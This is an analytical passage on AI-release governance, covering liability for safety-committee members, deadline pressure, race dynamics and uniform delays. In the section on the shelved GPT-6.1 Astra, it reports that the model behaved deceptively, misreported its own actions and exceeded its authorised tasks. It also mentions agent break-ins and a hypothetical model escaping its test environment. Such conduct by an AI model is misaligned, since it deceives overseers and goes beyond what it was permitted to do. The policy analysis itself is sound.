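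Immunity for refusals should have limits because, as Fried and Reiter warn, directors who answer to nobody may do too much as well as too little. At Ben & Jerry's, for example, independent directors whom the parent company Unilever could not replace announced in 2021 that they would end ice-cream sales by the Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, and the next year it gave the licensee permanent rights. The example is from outside AI, and Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes that the paper discusses.

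### A middle rule

A statute could protect honest decisions in both directions and punish dishonesty:

> A member of a safety committee is not personally liable for voting to approve, delay or refuse a release if the member read the required file, disclosed any conflict of interest and voted in good faith. This protection does not apply to a member who (a) approved a release knowing that it would break a legal requirement or a condition set by the committee; (b) concealed or misstated material evidence; or (c) voted for personal gain. A member who deliberately avoided evidence is treated as having known what it showed.

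Clause (a) is worded so that knowing about a defect is not enough to make a member liable. Everyone on the committee in the worked case knows about the bypass, and most models have some known defect. If knowledge were enough, no sensible member would approve a release. The last sentence is meant to stop members from avoiding liability by not reading the file.

In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and covering up a felony by hiding a data breach. The charges concerned his conduct after the breach, so the jury didn't have to decide whether Uber's security had been good enough.

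The law should also forbid the company from reimbursing a member who concealed evidence. Because members would rarely face damages, the company must remain liable for a harmful release.

The rule would not make a lazy but honest member work harder. Someone who reads the whole file, misunderstands it and votes in good faith would pay nothing. Removing that member is a better remedy than a lawsuit, provided that a court or regulator makes the decision rather than management.

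### The worked case under each rule

Suppose a member votes on day −5 to release the model to everyone on day 0, because staff report that monitoring will catch attackers. On day 12, criminals use the bypass and do $5 billion of damage. Suppose instead that the member votes with the committee to block the release. The model goes on sale on day 27, the delay costs the company $540 million, and shareholders sue. For the table, suppose also that the member is a director and that an AI law has adopted each of the foreign or medical rules in turn.

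| Rule | The member who approves | The member who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Delaware law | Safe if the member honestly relied on the staff | Safe if informed and free of conflicts |
| OpenAI's mission-only clause | At risk if the member voted to protect sales | A claim over lost profit should fail |
| Qualified Person | Suspension if the member skipped a required check | No sanction |
| Peer-review immunity | Immune after a reasonable effort to find the facts | Immune on the same terms |
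| Responsible officer | Possible conviction, even if honest, if the release broke the law | No offence |
| Middle rule | Immune unless dishonest | Immune unless dishonest |

Under the middle rule, the outcome depends on details that the table leaves out. Suppose a test had shown that the monitoring missed 40% of simulated attacks. A member who recorded this figure and explained why the release was still acceptable would keep the immunity, even though the judgment turned out to be terrible, but a member who removed the figure from the committee's written reasons would lose it.

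The member who refuses would lose the immunity if they secretly owned shares in the rival that launches on day 20. Without such an interest, the immunity would cover the refusal even if engineers later found that nobody could have used the bypass to do serious damage.

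## How release deadlines affect the people who review a model

Committee members may approve a model they have doubts about because the launch is three days away, even if they have no reason to fear a lawsuit.

### What a fixed date does to a review

Testing comes last, so it loses time whenever earlier work overruns. If training ends two weeks late and the launch date stays the same, testers have two weeks less.

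Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a serious bypass, and that testers have a 5% chance of finding it each day if it exists. In 60 days they would find it 95% of the time, so if they found nothing, the chance of a bypass would fall to 2%. In six days they would find it only 26% of the time, so if they found nothing, the chance of a bypass would still be 24%.

How much this matters depends on who has the burden of proof. If reviewers have to show that the model is unsafe, they must approve it after either test, because neither found anything. If the developer has to show that the model is safe enough, a 24% chance of a serious bypass is a good reason to keep testing. Near a launch date, the burden of proof can shift from the developer to the reviewers without anyone deciding that it should.

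Deadline pressure is worse when files arrive late. A committee that receives a test result the evening before launch can read it but has no time to have the test repeated.

Money the developer has already spent often influences the committee's decision too, though it shouldn't. By launch week the developer may have paid $30 million for advertising, which it can't recover whatever the committee decides. The committee can legitimately consider new costs, such as refunds to customers who were promised access.

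Committee members may know the engineers who worked weekends to finish the model. A member with only a moderate concern may keep quiet rather than disappoint them.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The best measurements of deadline pressure come from drug regulation. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid the FDA fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency has had to meet review deadlines. It has six months to review a priority drug. For other drugs, it originally had 12 months, which Congress cut to ten in 1997. The FDA was supposed to meet the deadline for nine drugs out of ten and could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it didn't.

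Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before their deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious label warning.

FDA staff, including the economist Clark Nardinelli, disputed the data and did not find the link in their own analysis. The authors corrected their figures but said the pattern remained.

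A later, longer study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), examined the timing of FDA approvals for 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. For other drugs, the peak in approvals moved from month 12 to month 10 when Congress changed the deadline. This is strong evidence that the deadlines affected when the FDA approved drugs.

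The authors then compared the safety records of 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007.

| Later event | Odds ratio for approval just before the deadline |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 |
| New black-box warning | 3.27 |
| Withdrawal of a dosage form | 1.54 (not statistically significant) |

With an odds ratio of 6.92, if 2% of other drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, about 12% of those approved just before the deadline would be withdrawn. But withdrawals are rare, and the standard error implies that the true ratio could plausibly range from about 1.5 to 32.

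Difficult drugs might take longer to review and also cause more problems later. The study adjusted for each drug's disease, novelty and priority, and for the company's experience, but could not measure difficulty directly. However, the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which were presumably at least as difficult.

The 2012 study shares a lead author and many drugs with the first, so it isn't an independent replication. But in a separate sample of 222 drugs and biological products approved from 2001 to 2010, safety problems were also about 1.9 times as frequent after approvals close to the deadline. Safety problems were less than half as frequent after reviews of under 200 days. This suggests that speed alone isn't the problem, although easy cases probably get the fastest reviews.

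Carpenter and colleagues suspect the damage happens at the end of the review, when staff rush the label warnings or have no time to consult outside experts. They found that drugs were less likely to go before an advisory committee once deadlines applied. The deadlines may still have done more good than harm, since patients got useful drugs sooner.

Even an informal deadline can have this effect. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved at these times were associated with more hospitalisations and deaths.

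A safety committee reviews fewer products than the FDA and has weeks instead of months, so these ratios can't predict how often it would make a mistake. But it would be similarly tempted to leave difficult questions until the end and then settle them too quickly.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had tried to stop the launch the previous evening, according to testimony to the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the accident.

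1. In the afternoon the engineers learned that the air temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C), and worried that cold O-rings would seal too slowly.
2. In a conference call that began at 8:45 p.m., Thiokol advised NASA not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.
3. A NASA official, George Hardy, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he would not launch against it. His colleague Lawrence Mulloy disputed the engineers' reasoning.
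4. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. A senior executive, Jerry Mason, asked the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat".
5. Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation, and NASA launched the next morning.

Lund told the commission that his company had always had to show that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, it tried to prove that it was not ready, and "couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". The engineer Roger Boisjoly described the same reversal. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that such proof was impossible, and five joints held even on the fatal flight.

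Mason and Lund remembered the private discussion as calm and rational, and Mason said NASA's comments made little difference to him. Lund was also explaining his decision after it had turned out terribly. But he and Boisjoly took opposite sides that night, which makes their agreement about the burden of proof more convincing.

Hardy's promise gave Thiokol a veto in practice, but NASA was its customer, and the company gave up the veto the same evening. A statute could make the burden of proof explicit by requiring the committee to record the evidence that a model is safe enough, and by treating missing evidence as a reason to wait.

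Who hears the objection also matters. Before the Challenger launch, the NASA manager Stanley Reinartz decided not to pass the engineers' concern to the senior officials responsible for the launch. The Presidential Commission also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call where the engineers raised it. An AI law should therefore let staff take an objection directly to the committee, even on the evening before a release.

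### Shortened and skipped reviews of AI models

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date. According to the newspaper's mostly unnamed sources, the company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

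In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had days to assess its newest models, compared with months for some earlier ones. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. This report also relied largely on anonymous sources, and neither article showed that a dangerous defect had reached the public because of a short test. Both describe older models, so they provide little evidence of how OpenAI tests its models now.

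A company in a hurry can skip a review. In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to assess new models before release. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 in tests of its Bing search engine in India, then confirmed that some tests had included an early version that the board had not yet reviewed. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes this deployment as one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.

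The other dispute concerns a later model, apparently GPT-4 Turbo, whose release Musk's lawyer raised in *Musk v. Altman*. In a video deposition shown at the trial in May 2026, OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had exempted a new model from the board's review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*).

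Murati testified under oath and had worked closely with Altman, but this is still one person's account of what he told her. She also said he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk planned to appeal. The case was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Murati was right about the safety board.

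The two disputes suggest that a committee needs to hear about a release from someone other than the executive who wants it, though neither proves that a launch date caused the missed or disputed review.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI also found it better at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help.

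CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to the company. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but the press accounts don't identify who made the final decision or mention a vote by the Safety and Security Committee or a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. Either body may have been involved, but the case isn't evidence that a committee stopped the release.

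The cancelled release does show that a developer can give up a planned launch at an awkward moment, but OpenAI had other new models to offer its customers. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, and that others were coming soon. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after its agents' break-ins, so releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been unusually embarrassing. A company with one major product and an impatient investor might have decided differently.

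### What each power changes

None of the powers removes every pressure on the committee.

| Power | Pressure it reduces | Pressure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Members are less responsible for stopping a launch | Short reviews, late files and the burden of proof |
| Comply-or-explain | Management also has to justify its position | Short reviews and late files |
| Suspensory hold | Members get more time | A new deadline when the hold expires |
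| Binding veto | The launch date no longer ends the review, and the developer has to win approval | Money already spent, loyalty and the daily cost of delay |
| Override notice | Members know that a regulator will hear their objection | Short reviews, and pressure not to object |

Comply-or-explain can shorten the review. In the worked case, the three days' notice cuts the time the committee has to make a recommendation after hearing about the bypass from six days to three. An override notice with the same waiting period has the same effect unless management moves the launch.

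A hold relieves time pressure only temporarily. If the release can go ahead when the hold expires, members who are still unsure on the last day are in much the same position as Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch, because they must find a definite defect or let the release proceed.

A veto gives the most protection from deadline pressure, provided the developer can't release the model without the committee's explicit approval. But the members still know that every extra day costs $20 million, and their colleagues will remind them of it.

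### Countermeasures

A minimum review time would stop management from cutting the committee's work to a few days. Unlike the FDA's deadlines, it would not penalize the committee for taking longer. Management would probably still plan for the shortest review the law allows, so the minimum has to be long enough for outside experts to examine the difficult results.

The start date of a minimum review period matters as much as its length. The table applies a 14-day minimum to the worked case, in which the repair takes ten days and testers finish checking it on day 7.

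| The 14 days start when | Earliest release | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| The committee receives the first file (day −10) | Day 4 | $80 million |
| The file includes the bypass result (day −6) | Day 8 | $160 million |
| Testers finish checking the repair (day 7) | Day 21 | $420 million |

If the review period starts when the committee receives the first file, it can end before the repair is ready. If it restarts after the repair, the release slips past the rival's launch on day 20. The best compromise is to start the period when the committee receives the complete file, including the bypass result, and add a few days only if the repair arrives too late for the committee to check it. Here the committee would have one day left after the tests, so it might need two more. A release on day 10 would cost $200 million.

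A law could also forbid developers from announcing a launch date before the committee approves the model. This would prevent some of the advertising costs and public promises that make a delay harder, and anyone could see whether a company had complied. But management would still face deadlines from private targets, customer contracts and conferences. A milder rule would let companies announce a date if they stated clearly that the model still needed approval.

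Pay is easier to regulate. Committee members could receive a fixed fee, with no shares or launch bonus, and safety staff's bonuses could depend on the quality of their tests. Most employees of a frontier developer would probably still have some financial interest, because a successful release may raise the value of their shares. Cohen and colleagues also found rushed approvals even without explicit quotas or incentives, which suggests that pay rules wouldn't be enough.

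*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, a Cato Institute brief on the same research, outlines two other remedies. Regulators could spread approvals more evenly over the year, or put some drugs approved in busy periods into a "holding tank" for another review before they go on sale. Spreading out approvals would help a developer that launches several models in a month. The committee could also hold a second review whenever it approves a model within two days of receiving an important test result. Vetted customers could use the model in the meantime, and members who had agreed late at night could change their minds before everyone else got access.

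## One developer's veto compared with a delay that binds all developers

A developer that waits for its safety committee may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait. If the rival's model is just as dangerous, the public may gain little from the delay. A uniform delay, a minimum waiting time that binds every covered developer, is meant to deal with both problems.

### A game with two developers

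Suppose developers A and B each have a new model with a safeguard that needs repair. Each can release its model now or wait for the repair. The table shows each company's payoff from each outcome in arbitrary units, with A's first.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to release a model or wait. If B waits, A gets a payoff of 4 from releasing and 3 from waiting. If B releases, A gets 1 from releasing and 0 from waiting. A therefore does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

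A binding veto at A alone forces A to wait. B still prefers to release, so the payoffs are 0 for A and 4 for B. A uniform delay forces both to wait, and each gets 3.

If a law gave every developer a committee with a veto, the result would be somewhere in between. Suppose A's committee blocks a defective model with probability p and B's with probability q, each without knowing what the other does. A's expected payoff is then

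1 + 3q − p

If both committees block half of the defective models, each company gets 2 on average. Under the formula, a strict committee also costs its own company money and helps the rival, so management has one more reason to choose members who rarely object.

These payoffs leave out harm to the public. A's veto keeps one dangerous model off the market, so the public may be better off when only B sells its model (0, 4) than when both do (1, 1).

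### When one veto still helps

A loses much less from the veto if it has a large lead, because B then has nothing to release while A waits. A gets 3 from waiting and 4 from releasing, so the veto lowers its payoff by one unit. In the worked case, a ten-day repair lets the developer release on day 7, 13 days before its rival. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that American developers are usually within a few months of each other and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. A leading developer can often delay a release by a few weeks without losing its lead, but seldom by half a year.

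Customers might also prefer the developer that waited. Suppose this preference moves two units from a company that releases alone to the one that waits, so that each gets 2. Waiting is then better for A whatever B does, because A gets 3 instead of 2 if B waits and 2 instead of 1 if B releases. Moving any amount above one unit has the same effect. A veto would then not hurt the company, and it would stop managers who had misjudged their customers from releasing.

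In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that this kind of pressure is strong. His main example is recruitment. After a few candidates told other companies that they had chosen Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies became more interested in that practice. But this is his account of his own company, and job applicants in AI can judge a safety practice better than most customers can.

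How much A's veto benefits the public depends on whether another model could cause the same harm. If A's model tends to break out of its test environment, A's veto prevents that harm no matter what B sells. If both models can help a criminal write malicious code, criminals may use B's instead. If the expected harm is $500 million, A's veto prevents all of it when nobody switches to B's model, but only $100 million of it when switching preserves 80% of the harm.

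A developer that had to pay for harm caused by its own model would also have more reason to wait. If these payments lowered the value of any release by two units, A would get 2 if it released alone and −1 if both developers released, so waiting would again be better whether or not the other developer released.

The uniform delay works less well if a third developer, C, isn't covered by the law. A and B then lose customers to C while they wait, much as A did under the single veto. How much they lose depends on how far behind C is. A six-week delay matters little if C needs another six months to build a comparable model, but it matters a lot if C will have one ready within a week.

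### Research on AI races

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) is the best-known formal model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each can give up some safety for speed. The chance of disaster depends on how much safety the winner kept. Extra teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger. More surprisingly, information can too, because teams that know the race is close have more reason to cut safety.

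Later work questions how often the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which safe developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly, while unsafe ones risk a setback that hurts only themselves. The paper distinguishes short races from long ones and finds that private and common interests conflict only under certain conditions. Regulation that ignores those conditions could make things worse.

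Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the prisoner's dilemma and reject it. They argue that racing increases the danger to everyone, including the developer that races, and makes opponents more likely to race too. They also argue that supporters of racing may overestimate the prize. If they are right, releasing alone might be worth 2 instead of 4. A would then prefer to wait if it expected B to wait, but would still release if it expected B to release. The remaining problem is trust, which a veto at one company could help solve. If B could see that A's committee would block the model, B's best choice would be to wait as well, and both would get 3. A secret veto, or one that A's board could easily remove, would not have this effect.

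*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to this view. Pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe choices immediately brought faster progress and more money, but also a growing personal risk, which could reach 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The paper concludes that players' attitudes to risk did not fully explain unsafe choices, which also arose from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. Volunteers in a game are a poor substitute for a company's board, although executives presumably also fear falling behind.

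Separate vetoes become less reliable as the number of developers grows. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome. Suppose ten developers have the same dangerous capability and each developer's committee would block its release 90% of the time. If the committees decide independently, the chance that all ten block it is 35%.

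### What developers have promised

Developers have tended to make their promises depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. This clause protects OpenAI from the payoff of 0, but rivals can also infer from it that OpenAI might not wait if they don't.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate with a conditional one. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This matches the game fairly well, since a developer with a large lead loses the least by pausing. But developers are most tempted to release too early in a close race, so the old pledge would have mattered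 most in the cases the new policy leaves out.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called for slower progress across the industry. He committed Anthropic alone to accepting outside evaluators with access like an employee's, but proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate to limit the pace of development. He described some of this coordination as "legally challenging" without government support. The essay links its central phrase to *Pacing the Frontier*, an employees' letter, which can put pressure on a company but doesn't bind management.

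OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had raised a similar possibility, an agreed yearly limit on the growth of AI capability. On 30 November 2026, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI proposed shared capability thresholds. To pass the first one, a developer would have to show that it could still monitor its models reliably. OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text.

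The idea builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A legal threshold would need a measure that a regulator could reproduce. Publishing progress also tells rivals how close the race is, a drawback that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman identified.

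While no common rule exists, a company gives up very little by promising to wait if everyone else does. The pauses of 2026 are better evidence than such promises of what developers will do alone.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) and work on Astra, and slowed other development, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. It paused again in September and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI gave no figure for the cost of the September pause. It complained that it often had to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed similar standards.

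Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI reports that no particular incident caused the decision, and that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue, and that this will recover some of the lost time.

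METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a complete stop of six weeks would lose about as much progress as a 12-week stop would have a year earlier.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, but the rise may have had little to do with the delay. The essay announcing it also described how Claude had helped Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell as investors noticed this passage. Any loss of customers would come only in 2027, when the model is late.

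The pauses show that a developer will sometimes wait without any assurance from its rivals. However, management chose them during a year of serious incidents and heavy public pressure, and could end them at any time. They are weak evidence of how a developer would act when its committee stops a launch that management wants.

### Proposals for a common wait

Several proposals and one voluntary trial would add a fixed delay before a developer releases a new model or uses it to build the next one.

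| Proposal | Period | What it comes before |
|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Act (S.5061) | At least 21 days' access for the National Security Agency | Release |
| June 2026 executive order, voluntary | Up to 30 days' access for the government | Release |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | 45 days' access for a federal board | Release |
| Amodei's principles for a law | About 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | Use of a much more capable model to improve the next one |
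| Anthropic's own trial | 14 days after training | The same use, at Anthropic only |

Both bills in the table come from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia. He introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. A Republican objection blocked it on 29 September 2026. Belmore (2026) reported two days later, in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, that Warner would not give up.

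If Congress doesn't pass the bill before early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Their chances should then be better, because Democrats will control both chambers. A spokeswoman for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has promised comprehensive AI legislation, and the Republican Ted Cruz hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that the White House may respond coolly, and President Trump could veto a bill.

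Other federal proposals would let the government stop individual companies or models instead of delaying all developers. Under the Frontier Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* lists the act among several pending bills. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft with a power to block models and a clause overriding state AI laws.

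### Is 45 days' access really a delay?

Giving the board 45 days' access to a model delays its release only if the developer finishes training less than 45 days before the planned launch. If the developer finishes 60 days before launch and spends that time testing, the board can examine the model in the same period and the launch date stays the same. If it finishes only 20 days before, it has to launch 25 days late, which would cost $500 million at the worked case's $20 million a day. The rule therefore delays developers that rush to launch but not those that leave time for testing, which is roughly what a safety law should do.

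The law has to specify which version of the model the board receives. If the developer could hand over an early version, the 45-day period would rarely delay a release, but the board might test a model quite different from the one customers get. If every change restarted the period, engineers might leave a small defect unfixed to avoid another 45 days. A sensible rule would restart the period only for changes that could materially increase risk, and let repairs go ahead with a shorter check.

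Giving the government access to a model doesn't by itself stop a dangerous release. King & Spalding's *from voluntary engagement to mandatory access* notes that Warner's S.5061 would not require the government's approval before a release or compel a developer to reduce the risks. Under a rule like that, a developer could release the model on the last day of the access period even if officials had found a serious defect. A safety committee could still use the time to ask for more tests without being blamed for the wait.

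A uniform 45-day wait after submission also means that developers will compete to be first to submit rather than first to release, and they may cut short the tests they run before submitting. The payoffs of 3, 3 apply only if both companies use the delay to make their models safer.

### The costs of making everyone wait

A uniform delay holds back safe models as well as unsafe ones. Suppose ten models each wait 14 days, none of the wait overlaps with testing, and one model has a serious defect. The delay costs $2.8 billion, compared with $280 million for a hold on the defective model alone. The actual difference is smaller, because nobody knows in advance which model is defective and because developers lose fewer customers to rivals when the rivals have to wait too. Safety staff could also exempt a version from the delay if it is no more dangerous than one already reviewed.

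Foreign developers could catch up while American ones wait. A fixed wait before release delays every launch by the same amount, so it shortens the lead over developers the law doesn't cover only once. American developers with a lead of six to 12 months could wait 45 days and still be ahead. Amodei's wait before a model helps to build its successor could apply to each generation separately. If developers couldn't use that time for other progress, the waits would add 240 to 360 days over four generations, which could use up the whole lead.

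Open weights make the gap in coverage more serious. If a foreign company publishes a model's weights, people in the country with the delay can download them at once. A domestic developer would have to wait to publish its own, although the argument for a delay is stronger for open weights than for models that stay on the developer's servers.

The wait could also favour established companies, which can sell their older models in the meantime. A newcomer spending $10 million a month would need another $15 million to get through a 45-day delay. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing rules would massively benefit Anthropic and other large developers, and that open-source models may be their greatest long-term competitors. Large developers do have a commercial interest in such rules, but that doesn't show that the danger is invented. A revenue threshold like the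 $500 million in California's SB 53 would spare most newcomers, though it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

Finally, a developer could wait out the required delay without doing anything useful. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks a determined company could probably game any risk reports a law specified. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own policy. The same objection applies to a safety committee, but a committee can refuse to count a poor test.

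### Why developers can't simply agree to wait

Two companies in a prisoner's dilemma would normally try to agree, but American antitrust law makes this risky. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a "pacing agreement" as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act may forbid. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers only partial protection. The firm also lists private lawsuits and directors' duties to shareholders as risks.

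Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss joint limits. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies questioned whether the waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Republican senator Josh Hawley said "no, no, no" to any exemption, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

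Some critics see no need for an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse and argue that companies can hold safety talks without one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also raised the question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asking contributors whether existing law can already recognise genuine safety cooperation. Sharing a test method is easy to defend as safety cooperation, but agreeing on a launch date is much harder to defend because it resembles cartel behaviour. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, a narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would exempt the sharing of threat information. That exemption wouldn't cover an agreed delay.

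A delay set by statute largely avoids the antitrust problem, because each company is obeying the law instead of making a deal with its competitors. A committee that holds back only its own company's model, without consulting other companies' committees, is also fairly safe. Two committees that compared launch dates and agreed to wait for each other would not be safe, even if their motives were good.

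### A uniform minimum with a power to extend

A legislature could combine the two approaches by requiring every covered developer to wait at least 14 days after giving its committee and a regulator a complete file. A committee that confirmed a defect could extend its own developer's wait under the same limits as a hold, which allow one 14-day extension without outside approval.

The rival could still launch a model with the same defect. The committee should therefore report the defect in confidence to the regulator, which would test other developers' models for it. If the regulator reproduced the defect in the rival's model, the rival would also have to repair it before launch, without the companies having to speak to each other.

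In the worked case, the file is complete on day −6, once it includes the bypass, so the minimum ends on day 8. Suppose the repair takes 30 days and testers finish checking it on day 27. The committee's extension lasts until day 22, and the regulator approves the last five days. For the last row of the table, suppose the regulator reproduces the bypass in the rival's model on day 0, and the rival also needs 30 days to repair it and two days to test the repair.

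| Rule | This developer's release | Rival's release |
|---|---|---|
| No required wait | Day 0, bypass open | Day 20 |
| Veto at this developer alone | Day 27, repaired | Day 20 |
| 14-day minimum for both, no extension | Day 8, bypass open | Day 20, if its file is complete by day 6 |
| Minimum and extension, defect in this model only | Day 27, repaired | Day 20, on the same condition |
| Minimum and extension, defect in both models | Day 27, repaired | Day 32, repaired |

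The minimum delay alone isn't enough, because it ends before the defective model is repaired. Extending the delay for that model keeps it off the market but lets a rival with a sound model launch first. This is reasonable, since the rival shouldn't have to wait for someone else's repair, and the risk of launching second gives developers a reason to fix their safeguards early.

If both models have the defect, the developer that found it keeps its lead. Without the regulator's check, the rival could sell a model with the same bypass from day 20, and the developer would have been better off not looking for it. But a company might report a trivial weakness to hold up a competitor, so the regulator should delay the rival only for a defect serious enough to justify holding back the first model. The regulator would need skilled testers who could start within a day or two, and it would have to keep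 the bypass method secret from everyone except the engineers repairing the defect.

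## Whether courts would uphold each power

A developer could challenge a law on safety committees by arguing that only the board may run the company, that a state may not reorganise a company chartered elsewhere, or that federal law takes priority. It could also argue that releasing a model is protected speech, or that a legislature can't give legal power to a private committee. No court appears to have ruled on a law of this kind, so predictions have to rely on cases about films, pork, coal and shareholder agreements.

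### The board's authority

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts a company under the direction of its board, unless the corporation law or the company's charter provides otherwise. A binding veto takes a decision away from the board, so the veto's validity depends on its source.

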